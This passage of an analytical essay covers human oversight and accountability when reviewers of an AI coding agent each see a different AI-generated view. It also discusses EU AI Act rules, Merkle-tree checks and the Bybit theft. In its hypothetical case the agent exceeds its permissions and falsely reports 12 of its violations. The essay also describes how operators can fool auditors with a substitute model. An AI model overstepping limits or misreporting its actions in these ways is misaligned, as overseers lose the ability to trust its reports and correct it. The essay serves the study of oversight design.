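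Ojewale and colleagues built the software to show that such logging takes little extra code, and they leave the question of how auditors would use the logs to later studies. They also point out that a log shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. The engineering manager's entry shows that he saw the chart and then voted to keep the agent, but he might have voted the same way without seeing it.

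### What EU law requires of logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

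These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed their starting dates to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for systems that fall under EU product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices.

The EU AI Act doesn't guarantee that a reviewer's view can be replayed. Article 12 covers the logging of events in the AI system under review, but a separate tool usually generates the reviewer's view. The Act comes closest to covering what reviewers saw in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results, but they don't have to record what was on their screens. These logging rules apply to high-risk systems, and a coding agent probably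 wouldn't count as one unless a customer used it for a purpose that the Act lists.

Six months is also short compared with the seven years for financial audits. If the investigator began a year after the decision, the company could have lawfully deleted the agent's logs, and she would have nothing to compare the saved views with.

### Storage and privacy

The cost of storage is rarely a good reason to delete views. Suppose a large organisation has 1,000 reviewers who each generate 50 views a day, 250 days a year, and each saved view takes up two megabytes. They would produce 12.5 million views a year, or 25 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping one year's views would cost about $500 a month. After seven years of keeping every view, the monthly bill would be about $3,500.

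Having people read all this costs far more. Ojewale and colleagues expect that systems in constant use could produce millions of log entries, and that people will need software to summarise them and pick out anomalies. Our investigator might therefore read an AI-generated summary of the reviewers' logs, in which case somebody should log her screens too.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A log of every question and click shows how fast reviewers work, what they don't understand and when they take breaks. A manager could use it to rank them. Reviewers who know this may avoid questions that make them look ignorant, including ones they ought to ask, such as "what counts as a violation?" The profile may also contain material from unrelated conversations.

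Ojewale and colleagues warn that such logs should not become an excuse to monitor workers. They recommend keeping as little personal information as possible, preferring metadata to full text, and logging who accesses the log. This is good advice for most events, but replaying a view requires its full text. An organisation could compromise by recording only clicks that change what is on the screen, not how long a reviewer looks at it. It could also encrypt the saved views and give the key to somebody outside the reviewer's chain of command, who would use it only in a dispute or incident.

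If the company under review runs the auditor's view generator, it can tell from the auditor's questions what the auditor suspects. The auditor's firm should therefore keep the auditor's part of the log, and preferably run the generator as well.

### Several signatures on a false screen

A complete log of what the reviewers saw is of little use if the screens were false. In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.46 billion after relying on false screens.

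Bybit kept much of its customers' money in an offline wallet. To move money out, several employees had to approve the transaction in Safe{Wallet}, another company's software. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three had to sign. This rule protects against one careless or dishonest employee.

The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, changed what the reviewers saw on screen. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how they tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer, took over his computer and used his access to change the code of the web interface. The result was a kind of bespoke view, made for one group of reviewers. The new code affected only certain Bybit wallets, so Safe{Wallet}'s other customers had nothing unusual to notice.

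On February 21, the signers saw a routine transfer to the usual destination and approved it, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves the money. An investigator at the analytics firm Chainalysis said the signers hadn't checked the full details on the separate hardware device that held their keys, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers can make different mistakes. Here they all relied on the same altered interface, so three approvals offered little more protection than one. Comparing screens wouldn't have helped either, because they would have matched.

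People who work on digital signatures have a principle for this called "what you see is what you sign". The screen should show signers exactly what the data they are signing will do. Xerox PARC's similar phrase, "what you see is what I see", is about whether two people's screens match, not whether a screen matches the data behind it.

In an AI review, a reviewer's approval should cover the saved view, the exact version of the record and the decision. Nobody could then swap the chart and claim the engineering manager had approved the new one. This wouldn't protect him from a chart that was false when he approved it, so he also needs a check that doesn't depend on the view generator, such as a small program from another supplier that counts the runs and violations directly.

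The Wilson Center also lists checking the raw transaction data against the interface among the steps that could have prevented the theft. Bybit's signers already had a second device to check and didn't use it properly. Reviewers may likewise skip or misuse an optional check, so the tool should compare the figures automatically and block approval if they differ.

### Checking that everyone has the same record

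If the agent's operator supplies the record that the independent program reads, the operator could give the auditor a cleaned-up copy and everyone else the real one. The auditor's view would then accurately reflect a false record.

Reviewers can detect this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It reduces the whole record to one short code that they can compare. For a record of only four runs, it works like this:

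1. The operator hashes each run, which gives a = H(run 1), b = H(run 2), c = H(run 3) and d = H(run 4).
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d).
3. It does the same with the results until only one hash is left, called the root: root = H(e, f).
4. It signs the root together with the time and the number of runs, so that it can't later deny having issued it.
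5. Each reviewer's tool displays the signed root next to the view, and the reviewers compare roots.

If the roots match, the operator has committed to the same record for every reviewer. Changing one character in run 3 would change c, which would change f and then the root. Three reviewers in a meeting could read their roots aloud, or their tools could compare them automatically.

A reviewer can use the root without seeing the whole record. The account manager is allowed to read only her customer's 150 runs, but she can still check that each of them is in the record everyone else has. In the four-run example, a reviewer who has run 3 needs only d and e. She calculates c from the run, f from c and d, and the root from e and f. With 2,000 runs, the proof for run 1,482 takes 11 hashes. The operator can add a random number to each run before hashing it to stop people from guessing the contents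 of short runs from their hashes.

The tree can also grow. If the agent makes 85 more runs between Monday and Thursday, a second kind of proof shows that the new record of 2,085 runs contains the original 2,000, unchanged and in the same order. This lets reviewers who opened their tools on different days check their roots against each other.

Certificate Transparency uses hash trees in this way. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. A certificate issued to an impostor could go unnoticed for a long time, so certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Each log publishes a signed root of its tree.

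A dishonest log could keep two trees, one for the victim's browser that includes the impostor's certificate and one for the bank that leaves it out. Each tree would pass every test on its own. This is called a split view, and people can expose it by comparing the roots they received. If two signed roots cover the same number of entries but don't match, they prove that the log is dishonest.

Such comparisons are hard to arrange among millions of browsers, and browser makers also rely on other safeguards, such as requiring each certificate to appear in more than one log. But three reviewers who already meet could make the comparison in a minute.

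A matching root doesn't prove that a view's figures are correct, because the view generator could display the correct root and take its numbers from somewhere else. An independent program has to recalculate the figures from all the runs under that root, not just the ones the view cites. Proofs for the account manager's 45 violations would show that all 45 are in the record, but wouldn't rule out others.

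The operator could also have left a run out before it built the tree. A hash tree protects a record from later changes, but it can't show that the record was complete or true to begin with. The tree would also include the agent's 12 false reports. Website owners can spot a false certificate because they know which ones they asked for. A customer who keeps a list of the jobs it gave the agent could similarly notice that one is missing.

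Views drawn from a shared record can still be unfair. The auditor's 3%, the account manager's 30% and the engineering manager's 75% drop would all carry the same root and pass every check described so far, although each leaves out something that matters to the decision.

### The bouncer problem

A reviewer can recalculate numbers fairly easily, but may also have to judge an explanation from a system that somebody else runs. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to being turned away from a nightclub, where a bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will hide that and blame their shoes.

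A company can automate this trick in three steps. It first makes the decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as age. It then constructs a second model that uses only permitted features and gives the same answer for the one person being assessed. Finally, it explains the second model to that person. The explanation is true of them and fits the decision, so they have nothing to object to.

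Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no one can detect from a single explanation that a company has explained its decision with a second model, based on permitted features, instead of the one that made the decision. Such a second model always exists and is easy to find. For any one person, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted features give the answer the company needs.

Comparing two cases can expose the lie. In one of the paper's examples, the club says it rejected a 62-year-old for wearing a disguise, but it lets in a 49-year-old in the same disguise. The researchers call this an incoherent pair, meaning two people with the same permitted features who get different decisions. A model has at least one such pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature.

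The pairs can be hard to find. The researchers trained 30 neural networks on data about 1,000 bank customers to predict who was a credit risk. They then replaced sensitive features of real customers in the data with those of other customers. Replacing employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status (which the data combines into one feature) all at once changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

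If a fraction p of tests reveals a lie, the chance of finding at least one in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 4.25%, a user would need 107 tests for a 99% chance. The paper gives 160, but that many tests would give a 99.9% chance. If p is 0.27%, a user would need about 1,700 tests for a 99% chance. The service could also limit how many questions each user may ask. A user who finds no incoherent pair still hasn't proved that the service is honest.

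A group of reviewers has an advantage over one reviewer because its members already see different things. Suppose the operator's tool rates a violation as minor, and its explanation to the auditor is that the agent undid the change within an hour. The account manager may have a run where the agent also undid the change within an hour, but the tool rated the violation as serious. Neither reviewer could notice alone that the explanation doesn't fit both ratings. They would have to compare the explanations with the runs themselves, and they are less likely to do this by chance when each has a separate view.

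Le Merrer and Trédan suggest such pooling as a direction for research but didn't test it. They cite as a precedent a study that used 43 accounts to work out how Uber raised prices at busy times. Their proof also assumes a fixed model and explanations that state the full reason for a decision. A language model may explain two similar runs differently by chance. An incoherent pair from a view generator therefore shows that at least one explanation is wrong or incomplete, but not that anybody lied.

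Comparison also helps against an operator that treats auditors differently from everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that recognises an auditor's questions and answers them with a different model from the one it gives users. To detect this, the auditor needs to know in advance what plausible answers look like. The account manager and her customer could supply some of that knowledge, because they see what the agent does when nobody is auditing it.

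### When a reviewer has a reason to mislead

Pooling creates a new risk, because one of the reviewers may want the system to look good. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk among auditors who pool results to test whether a language model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor has private test cases, such as patient records, and shares only counts. In one test, the rates at which the model flagged comments about Christians and comments about Muslims as toxic differed by 22.8 percentage points.

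When the auditors were honest, pooling their data by adding up everyone's counts gave the correct answer. An individual auditor's cases were often unrepresentative, and when the auditors' data differed a lot, many of them found a bias in the wrong direction. Averaging their separate results did not correct this, for the same reason that the three reviewers can't average 30% and 0.8% to get the agent's overall rate.

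But the honest auditors had no way to check anyone else's counts. When two dishonest auditors joined a group of 20 and sent invented numbers, the estimated gap shrank so much that the model passed as fair. The usual remedy, ignoring outliers, would also exclude honest auditors with unusual data. The account manager would be excluded first, because 30% is ten times the overall rate.

Biswas and colleagues instead had the auditors report in rounds and compared each auditor's reports with their earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same cases, so their counts stay consistent. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting their counts to cancel out what the others report, and the program gives less weight to auditors whose counts shift like this. This cut the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, a moderately or very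 unfair model never passed as fair. Models close to the threshold were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict.

The method assumes that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the platform can't recognise the test questions. It also needs repeated reports, while the three reviewers will probably meet only once. But the reviewers can check each other's evidence, which Biswas and colleagues' auditors couldn't do because they couldn't share their private cases. If the engineering manager reports six violations in week 4, the auditor can open the 200 runs from that week, check them against the shared root and count the violations.

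## Who answers for a decision made from separate views

The three reviewers kept the coding agent with extra safeguards, and two months later it overwrote files at the account manager's customer. Suppose the main safeguard was a rule that the agent must report every time it exceeds its permissions, so that a person can step in. The rule failed because the agent's reports are sometimes false. It had already misreported 12 of the 60 recorded violations, but none of the three views included this. The customer now wants to know who will answer for the damage. Saved copies of the views can show what was on each screen, but not who was responsible for telling the reviewers about the 12 false reports.

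### What it means to answer for something

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting wrongs put right.

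People also use "accountable" to praise organisations that behave well. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue. The customer needs what he calls accountability as a mechanism, in which a forum can call an actor to account.

Three other words often stand in for accountability but mean something different:

| Term | Question | In the three-reviewer case |
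|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who has to explain the decision, and to whom? | The reviewers have to justify their approval to the company's board |
| Responsibility | Whose acts or omissions contributed, and could they have acted differently? | The auditor approved without asking for figures by customer |
| Liability | Who has to pay or accept a legal penalty? | The company may owe the customer compensation, whoever made the mistake |
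| Transparency | Can people get the information? | The auditor could have opened any of the 2,000 runs |

Transparency helps a forum hold people to account, but Bovens points out that it doesn't guarantee any particular forum will examine the information. The company could publish all 2,000 runs without anyone having to answer for them.

In this case, the company answers to the reviewers for the agent's behaviour before the decision, and the reviewers answer to the board for their approval after the damage. The engineering manager's position before the decision is awkward because he helps to judge an agent that his own team runs.

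### When each member of the forum gets a different account

Bovens divides account-giving into three stages: informing, debating and judging. Separate views weaken all three.

In the informing stage, a company that writes one report for all its reviewers has to answer for every sentence. With bespoke views, the company supplies the record and a view generator composes three accounts, which perhaps nobody at the company has read. If the engineering manager's chart misleads him, the company can reply that it never drew the chart. It can also truthfully say that it disclosed the 30% violation rate, even though only one reviewer saw it. A generated view can show that the agent exceeded its permissions in 45 of one customer's runs, but only the company can justify having let the agent keep working for that customer.

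The debating stage requires the forum to question the actor. A reviewer who types follow-up questions into a view generator is questioning a tool, which will face no consequences for a bad answer. The reviewer's colleagues also don't hear the questions, whereas in an ordinary hearing one person's question often prompts another's. If the auditor had heard the account manager ask about the 30%, he might have opened some of those runs and found that the agent's reports didn't match its actions.

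By the judging stage, the reviewers are approving different things. The auditor accepts an agent with a 3% violation rate, and the engineering manager accepts one whose violations are falling. The company can later say that the reviewers approved its agent, although none of them knowingly approved one that files false reports.

Bespoke views have one advantage for accountability. A company that knows all its reviewers will read the same 20 pages can polish those pages, but it can't prepare as easily for reviewers who may ask anything. Bovens notes that many actors change their behaviour because they expect a forum to judge them, and unpredictable questions could strengthen this effect. This advantage depends on the reviewers asking varied questions and on the company not controlling the AI that generates the views.

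Public bodies often give different accounts to different forums. They answer to courts, auditors, elected politicians, professional bodies and interest groups, which want different information and apply different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The separate views given to the auditor and the account manager cause trouble mainly because their verdicts are combined into one decision. They would cause much less if each reviewer gave a separate verdict and answered for it alone.

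### "I was not shown that"

When the board asks the reviewers why they approved the agent, each has an excuse:

- The auditor wasn't shown the 30% rate or the false reports.
- The account manager knew about the 30%, but wasn't shown the false reports and so had no reason to doubt the new safeguard.
- The engineering manager wasn't shown the violation rate, the troubled customer or the false reports.

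All these excuses are true. Thompson (1980) described the general problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Bespoke views add more contributors, including the people who built the view generator, wrote its standing instructions and supplied its model.

Bovens lists four strategies that a forum can use against the problem:

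| Strategy | Who answers | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The company as a whole | The people who made the mistakes may face no consequences |
| Hierarchical | The most senior person | The chief executive may not have seen any of the views |
| Collective | Every reviewer equally | The account manager knew about the troubled customer and the engineering manager didn't |
| Individual | Each person, in proportion to their contribution | The board has to find out what each person saw and could have asked |

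Bovens considers the individual strategy morally far better than the hierarchical and collective ones for imposing penalties. He accepts collective accountability for some small bodies that decide together, such as cabinets, and a panel of three may look like one of these. But punishing all the members equally is easier to defend if they read the same papers and could argue about them before deciding, which these reviewers could not do.

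The board needs a test for judging the reviewers individually. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) uses two criteria: the person's act or omission must have helped cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose all three reviewers approved the agent, and two approvals were enough to keep it. If the auditor had refused, the other two approvals would still have carried the decision. The same is true of each of the others, so by this test none of the three approvals was a cause. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other acts that were enough to produce the outcome. Without one surplus approval, both of the remaining approvals would have been necessary. Since any of the three could be the surplus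 one, each approval counts as a cause, and no reviewer can avoid this by saying that the others would have approved the agent anyway.

Ignorance is a better excuse, but Thompson accepts it only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. People are still responsible if they should have known that this kind of mistake was likely, even if they didn't foresee the exact failure. An experienced auditor should know that an average can hide one very bad customer, and an engineering manager should know that violations fall when people use an agent less, so their excuses are weak on those points. The auditor should probably also have asked whether the agent's reports were accurate. The account manager, who may never have opened a log before, has a better excuse for not asking.

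Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. No single reviewer caused the damage to the customer's files, but the auditor approved the agent without asking how its violation rate varied between customers. The board can fairly hold him to account for that.

Even a careful investigation may find only small individual mistakes behind a large harm. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the process, including the duty to look for weaknesses and either fix them or recommend changes. He admits that this involves even more people, but their duties are clear from the start.

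### Dividing the duties

Gaube and colleagues found a similar need for clear duties when they documented the oversight of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. They wrote down who did what and identified a risk that two designated overseers would each feel less responsible because the other was there.

When each reviewer sees a view made for them alone, four parties need a defined duty. A sensible principle is to give each duty to whoever is best placed to notice that something is missing from a view and add it.

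| Party | Duty | In the three-reviewer case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | To ask | Ask what else could change the decision, and state which facts the approval rests on |
| Builder of the view generator | Not to omit | Show every required fact, and disclose choices such as plotting violations instead of the rate |
| Organisation | To set what reviewers must see | Require the rate by customer and by week, and a check of the agent's reports against its actions |
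| Author of the request | To word it fairly | Ask "How has the violation rate changed?" instead of "Is the problem going away?" |

Reviewers use generated views because the record is too long to read, so the builder can't have a duty to show everything. The organisation therefore has to list the required facts before anyone can blame the builder for leaving one out. But no list will anticipate every problem, so reviewers still have to ask their own questions.

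The reviewer usually writes the request that produces a view, but an assistant might write it, or the company under review might offer a button with a ready-made request. Whoever wrote the ready-made request could steer the review without taking part in it. Each view should therefore display the exact request that produced it.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the list of required facts. Thompson wants people in such roles to be independent and knowledgeable, but warns that these qualities can conflict because people often learn how an organisation works through friendships with insiders. The engineering manager probably knows the agent better than anyone else on the panel, but he has the most to gain from a short list. It would be better for him to suggest items and for somebody outside his chain of command to decide which ones to include.

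In the original case, the organisation set no list, so it should answer first. The auditor and the engineering manager share some blame for not asking obvious questions. The builder should answer for a chart that suggested improvement when the violation rate hadn't changed.

### Three changes to the case

#### The reviewer asked a narrow question

If the organisation did require every view to include false reports, but the engineering manager asked only about the trend and the generator showed only the trend, the builder should answer for the omission. A list of required facts is meant to show reviewers what they wouldn't think to ask about, so a narrow question doesn't justify leaving those facts out. The manager might still have been careless, but he was entitled to assume that the required facts would appear.

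#### The generator guessed what the reviewer wanted

Now suppose there was no list, but the engineering manager's profile suggested that he liked trends and had little interest in individual incidents, so the generator left out the false reports. He is less at fault than if he had asked a narrow question, because he didn't know that the tool had filtered the facts for him. The builder should answer for the omission, along with the organisation if it allowed profiles to affect which facts appear.

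If he had instead told the tool to stop showing him incidents, his ignorance would be deliberate, and Thompson's test would give him no excuse. The case is harder if he had only closed the incident panel a few times and the tool then stopped showing it. He would have helped cause the omission without asking for it. The builder should still bear most of the blame, because the builder could have made the tool ask him before removing the panel for good.

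#### The missing fact was one click away

Finally, suppose the false reports were on a second tab that the engineering manager never opened. If the tab was labeled "12 false reports", he knew enough to see that he should open it, and he should answer for not doing so. If it was labeled "More details", he had no particular reason to click.

A builder who puts bad news behind a vague label still breaches the duty not to omit it. Warren and colleagues noted that people usually don't click on links to outside sources, so a builder should expect many reviewers to miss anything behind a click. Thompson's rule about predictable mistakes applies to builders as well as reviewers. Any fact important enough to be on the organisation's list should be on the first screen.

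These are judgments about who ought to answer. Contracts and courts may divide the legal liability differently.

### The risk of blaming the nearest person

A board with limited time may blame the reviewers and stop there. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in their position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

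One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved a misleading display. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

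Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Later investigations found wider causes, including the control room's design and managers who had tolerated a recurring blockage in the pipes. But the presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

Reviewers with bespoke views could end up in the same position, and good record-keeping could make this more likely. A log might show that the engineering manager looked at his chart for six minutes and opened no runs, which looks bad. There may be no comparable record of who told the generator, months earlier, to keep its pages short. Investigators tend to find fault where there is evidence of it, so the organisation should record the decisions of builders and managers as carefully as it records reviewers' clicks.

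Elish's argument has two good replies, though neither defeats it. The first is that blaming the system can excuse careless people. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and Thompson argues that having only bad options limits a person's responsibility without removing it. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for deciding not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks that a report that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

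The second reply is that reviewers have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced confusing alarms and had no direct reading of the water level. The engineering manager could have asked for the violation rate at any time, or opened a few runs. A reviewer becomes a crumple zone if the organisation allows only ten minutes for the review, withholds access to the record, or appoints someone without the skill to question the view. The board should therefore ask whether the reviewer could realistically have found the missing fact with the time, access and knowledge they had.

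Even a reviewer with enough time may not be fully in control. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while an AI system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel. Ji also objects that research on human control focuses on the person operating the system and neglects the people affected by the decision. Here the person affected is the customer, who should be able to question the reviewers instead of receiving another generated summary.

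### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act covers some of these duties for high-risk systems. Its *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

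The people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

An interface that hid the 12 false reports would make the first of these very difficult. But Article 14 mainly covers what overseers must be able to do, not how to divide the blame when overseers with a misleading view approve something they shouldn't have. The requirement for suitable interfaces clearly matters if a provider supplies the view generator as part of its system, but it is less clear how the article applies if a deployer buys a general dashboard tool from another company.

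There is also little official guidance on what counts as enough oversight. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the high-risk rules and published only one standard, on quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist might confirm that the reviewers have a dashboard and a stop button. An experiment could plant 12 false reports in a log and count how many the reviewers find, which would reveal much more about a view generator.

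#### Two people and one view generator

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face matching. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so some of the most consequential uses may be exempt.

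The Act doesn't define "separately", which could mean at least three things:

- Separate acts: each person records their own confirmation.
- Separate judgments: each person decides without knowing the other's answer.
- Separate evidence: each person can check the match without relying on the same possible source of error.

According to *Recital 73* in the Act's introduction, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Under the same recital, the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. This suggests that two separate verifications may satisfy the rule, even if both people use the same view generator.

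That reading could make the second person much less useful. Suppose two officers each miss 10% of false matches when looking at the original images, and their mistakes are independent. Together, they would miss 1%. Now suppose they rely on a generator that hides the crucial difference between the faces in 8% of false matches. They would both miss all of those and 1% of the rest, or about 9% in total. These numbers are invented, but any error that reaches both officers has this effect. It happened at Bybit, where signers approved a theft after seeing the same false screen.

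Views made separately for each officer can also hide a shared error. One officer might read about a matching scar and the other about the shape of the jaw, although both descriptions come from the same mistaken comparison. The officers would seem to have reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce harm, so "separately" should at least mean that each person makes their own judgment from the original images before seeing any generated explanation. The rule doesn't apply until December 2, 2027, so the Commission or a standards body still has time to clarify the word.

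### A precedent in political advertising

Political campaigns have already shown what happens when different people see different accounts of the same thing. When a party prints a promise on a poster, supporters, opponents and journalists can all see it. With targeted online ads, the party could promise cheaper fuel to drivers and higher fuel taxes to environmentalists. The two groups might never see each other's ads, and opponents and journalists couldn't challenge promises they didn't know about.

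The main remedy was the public ad archive, where anyone can look up political ads, including those aimed at other people. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) dates the company's transparency tools for such ads to 2018. An organisation could similarly let every reviewer open every other reviewer's views. The auditor could then have found the 30% rate on the account manager's page.

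The EU went further with a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) describes a shared European archive that opened for voluntary use on October 12, 2026. Its notices are to record who sponsored an ad, who paid for it or controls the sponsor, how much they spent, and whether the money came from inside the EU. A view generator could display a similar notice with each view, stating which organisation runs the generator, who wrote its standing instructions, and whether and how it used the reviewer's profile.

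But Meta had stopped accepting political ads in the EU four days before the regulation fully applied, calling its requirements unworkable. Google left the market too, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026). Who Targets Me, which tracks online political ads, thinks the regulation should have focused on transparency and verifying advertisers, without also restricting targeting. Parties and other political groups had spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before Germany's 2025 election. Who Targets Me argues that when the platforms withdrew, voters lost one of the few forms of online campaigning that anyone could trace to its source, while influencers and algorithmic feeds continued. Its claim that the withdrawal helped the far-right AfD, which had bought few ads, is harder to establish.

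Meta's ban also had gaps. Who Targets Me found that a few hundred ads mentioning German parties had still run, though they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported the same problem in Ireland, where Meta rejected forbidden ads once it knew about them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce their rules during Hungary's election in April 2026. An archive of political ads will likewise be incomplete if the platform doesn't recognise which ads are political.

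Publishing information about ads also doesn't show whether a platform's safeguards work. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), which covered online advertising in general, found that the EU's Digital Services Act had not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their ad systems from causing harm. In November 2026, the Commission held a meeting to review early experience with the political advertising rules, partly to make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

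The comparison with AI oversight has limits. Campaigns deliberately send different messages to win votes, while a view generator can mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. Three reviewers can also compare their screens far more easily than millions of voters can. But Bovens's point about transparency still applies, so an archive of views would need someone with a duty to read it. And if the official review tool becomes too slow or intrusive, reviewers may do what the platforms did and leave. They could paste part of the log into a personal chatbot, whose answer would not be archived.

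## Settling disagreements between reviewers who saw different things

A board can work out afterwards who was to blame for a bad decision, but it would be better if the reviewers settled their disagreements before deciding. When the three meet, the account manager wants to remove the coding agent from her customer's systems, while the auditor and the engineering manager want to keep it there with extra safeguards. They could argue for an hour without finding out why they disagree.

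### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The account manager has seen the 30% violation rate and the auditor hasn't | Sharing the facts |
| Different presentation of the same evidence | One view gives the 3% of runs that broke the rules, another the 97% that didn't | Looking at both versions |
| Different standards of proof | The auditor would act on a strong suspicion, but the engineering manager wants to be nearly certain | A rule on how sure reviewers must be |
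| Different values | The account manager worries most about her customer's files, and the engineering manager about the work the agent saves | A decision by somebody with the authority to weigh the two |

Reviewers who disagree can find out why by swapping their AI-generated views and judging again. If they then agree, the difference between the views caused the disagreement. Otherwise, the cause is probably their standards or values.

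In the three-reviewer case, the exchange would produce a fact that none of the views contained. The auditor has 60 violations in 2,000 runs and the account manager has 45 in 150, so the other customers must have had 15 in 1,850, or about 0.8%. The trouble is concentrated at one customer. But none of the three screens shows the number of runs per week, so nobody can tell whether the engineering manager's falling line is misleading until one of them checks the record.

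The test works better with numbers than with votes. Each reviewer could privately write down the chance that the agent will seriously damage this customer's files in the next three months, and the highest chance they would accept. These answers are invented:

| Reviewer | Chance before exchange | Chance after | Highest acceptable | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 15% | 40% | 20% | Keep | Remove |
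| Account manager | 60% | 40% | 10% | Remove | Remove |
| Engineering manager | 5% | 35% | 50% | Keep | Keep |

The reviewers' estimates ranged from 5% to 60% before the exchange and from 35% to 40% after it, so almost all of the gap came from their seeing different views. The engineering manager still votes to keep the agent because he accepts a higher risk, and another chart won't change how much risk he accepts.

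His limit of 50% could reflect his standard of proof or his values. Let K be the loss if the reviewers keep an agent that then does damage, and R the loss if they remove one that would have been harmless. If p is the chance of damage, removing the agent is better when pK is greater than (1 − p)R, which means when:

p > R / (R + K)

A limit of 50% fits someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. The auditor's limit of 20% implies that wrongly keeping the agent is four times as bad as the other mistake, and the account manager's 10% implies that it is nine times as bad. If the engineering manager agrees with the auditor about the losses, his limit should also be 20%, and he has been demanding too much proof. If he thinks the mistakes are equally bad, he and the auditor disagree about values.

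The test can give the wrong result. A gap may close because the engineering manager gives in to two colleagues, so the reviewers should write their second judgments privately too. The gap may also stay open even though the views caused it, because people who have already formed an opinion tend to discount facts that contradict it. The auditor may still give a higher estimate after the exchange because he has seen other agents fail. That experience is also evidence, but he may not think to mention it because it isn't on his screen.

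### When agreement misleads

Reviewers who agree have no obvious reason to exchange views, but their agreement can be wrong because they saw different things.

Suppose two reviewers would refuse a system if it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. Before either looks at the evidence, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that doubles those odds, and the two pieces are independent.

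- With one piece, the odds are 2 to 3, and the probability is 2/5, or 40%.
- With both pieces, the odds are 4 to 3, and the probability is 4/7, or about 57%.

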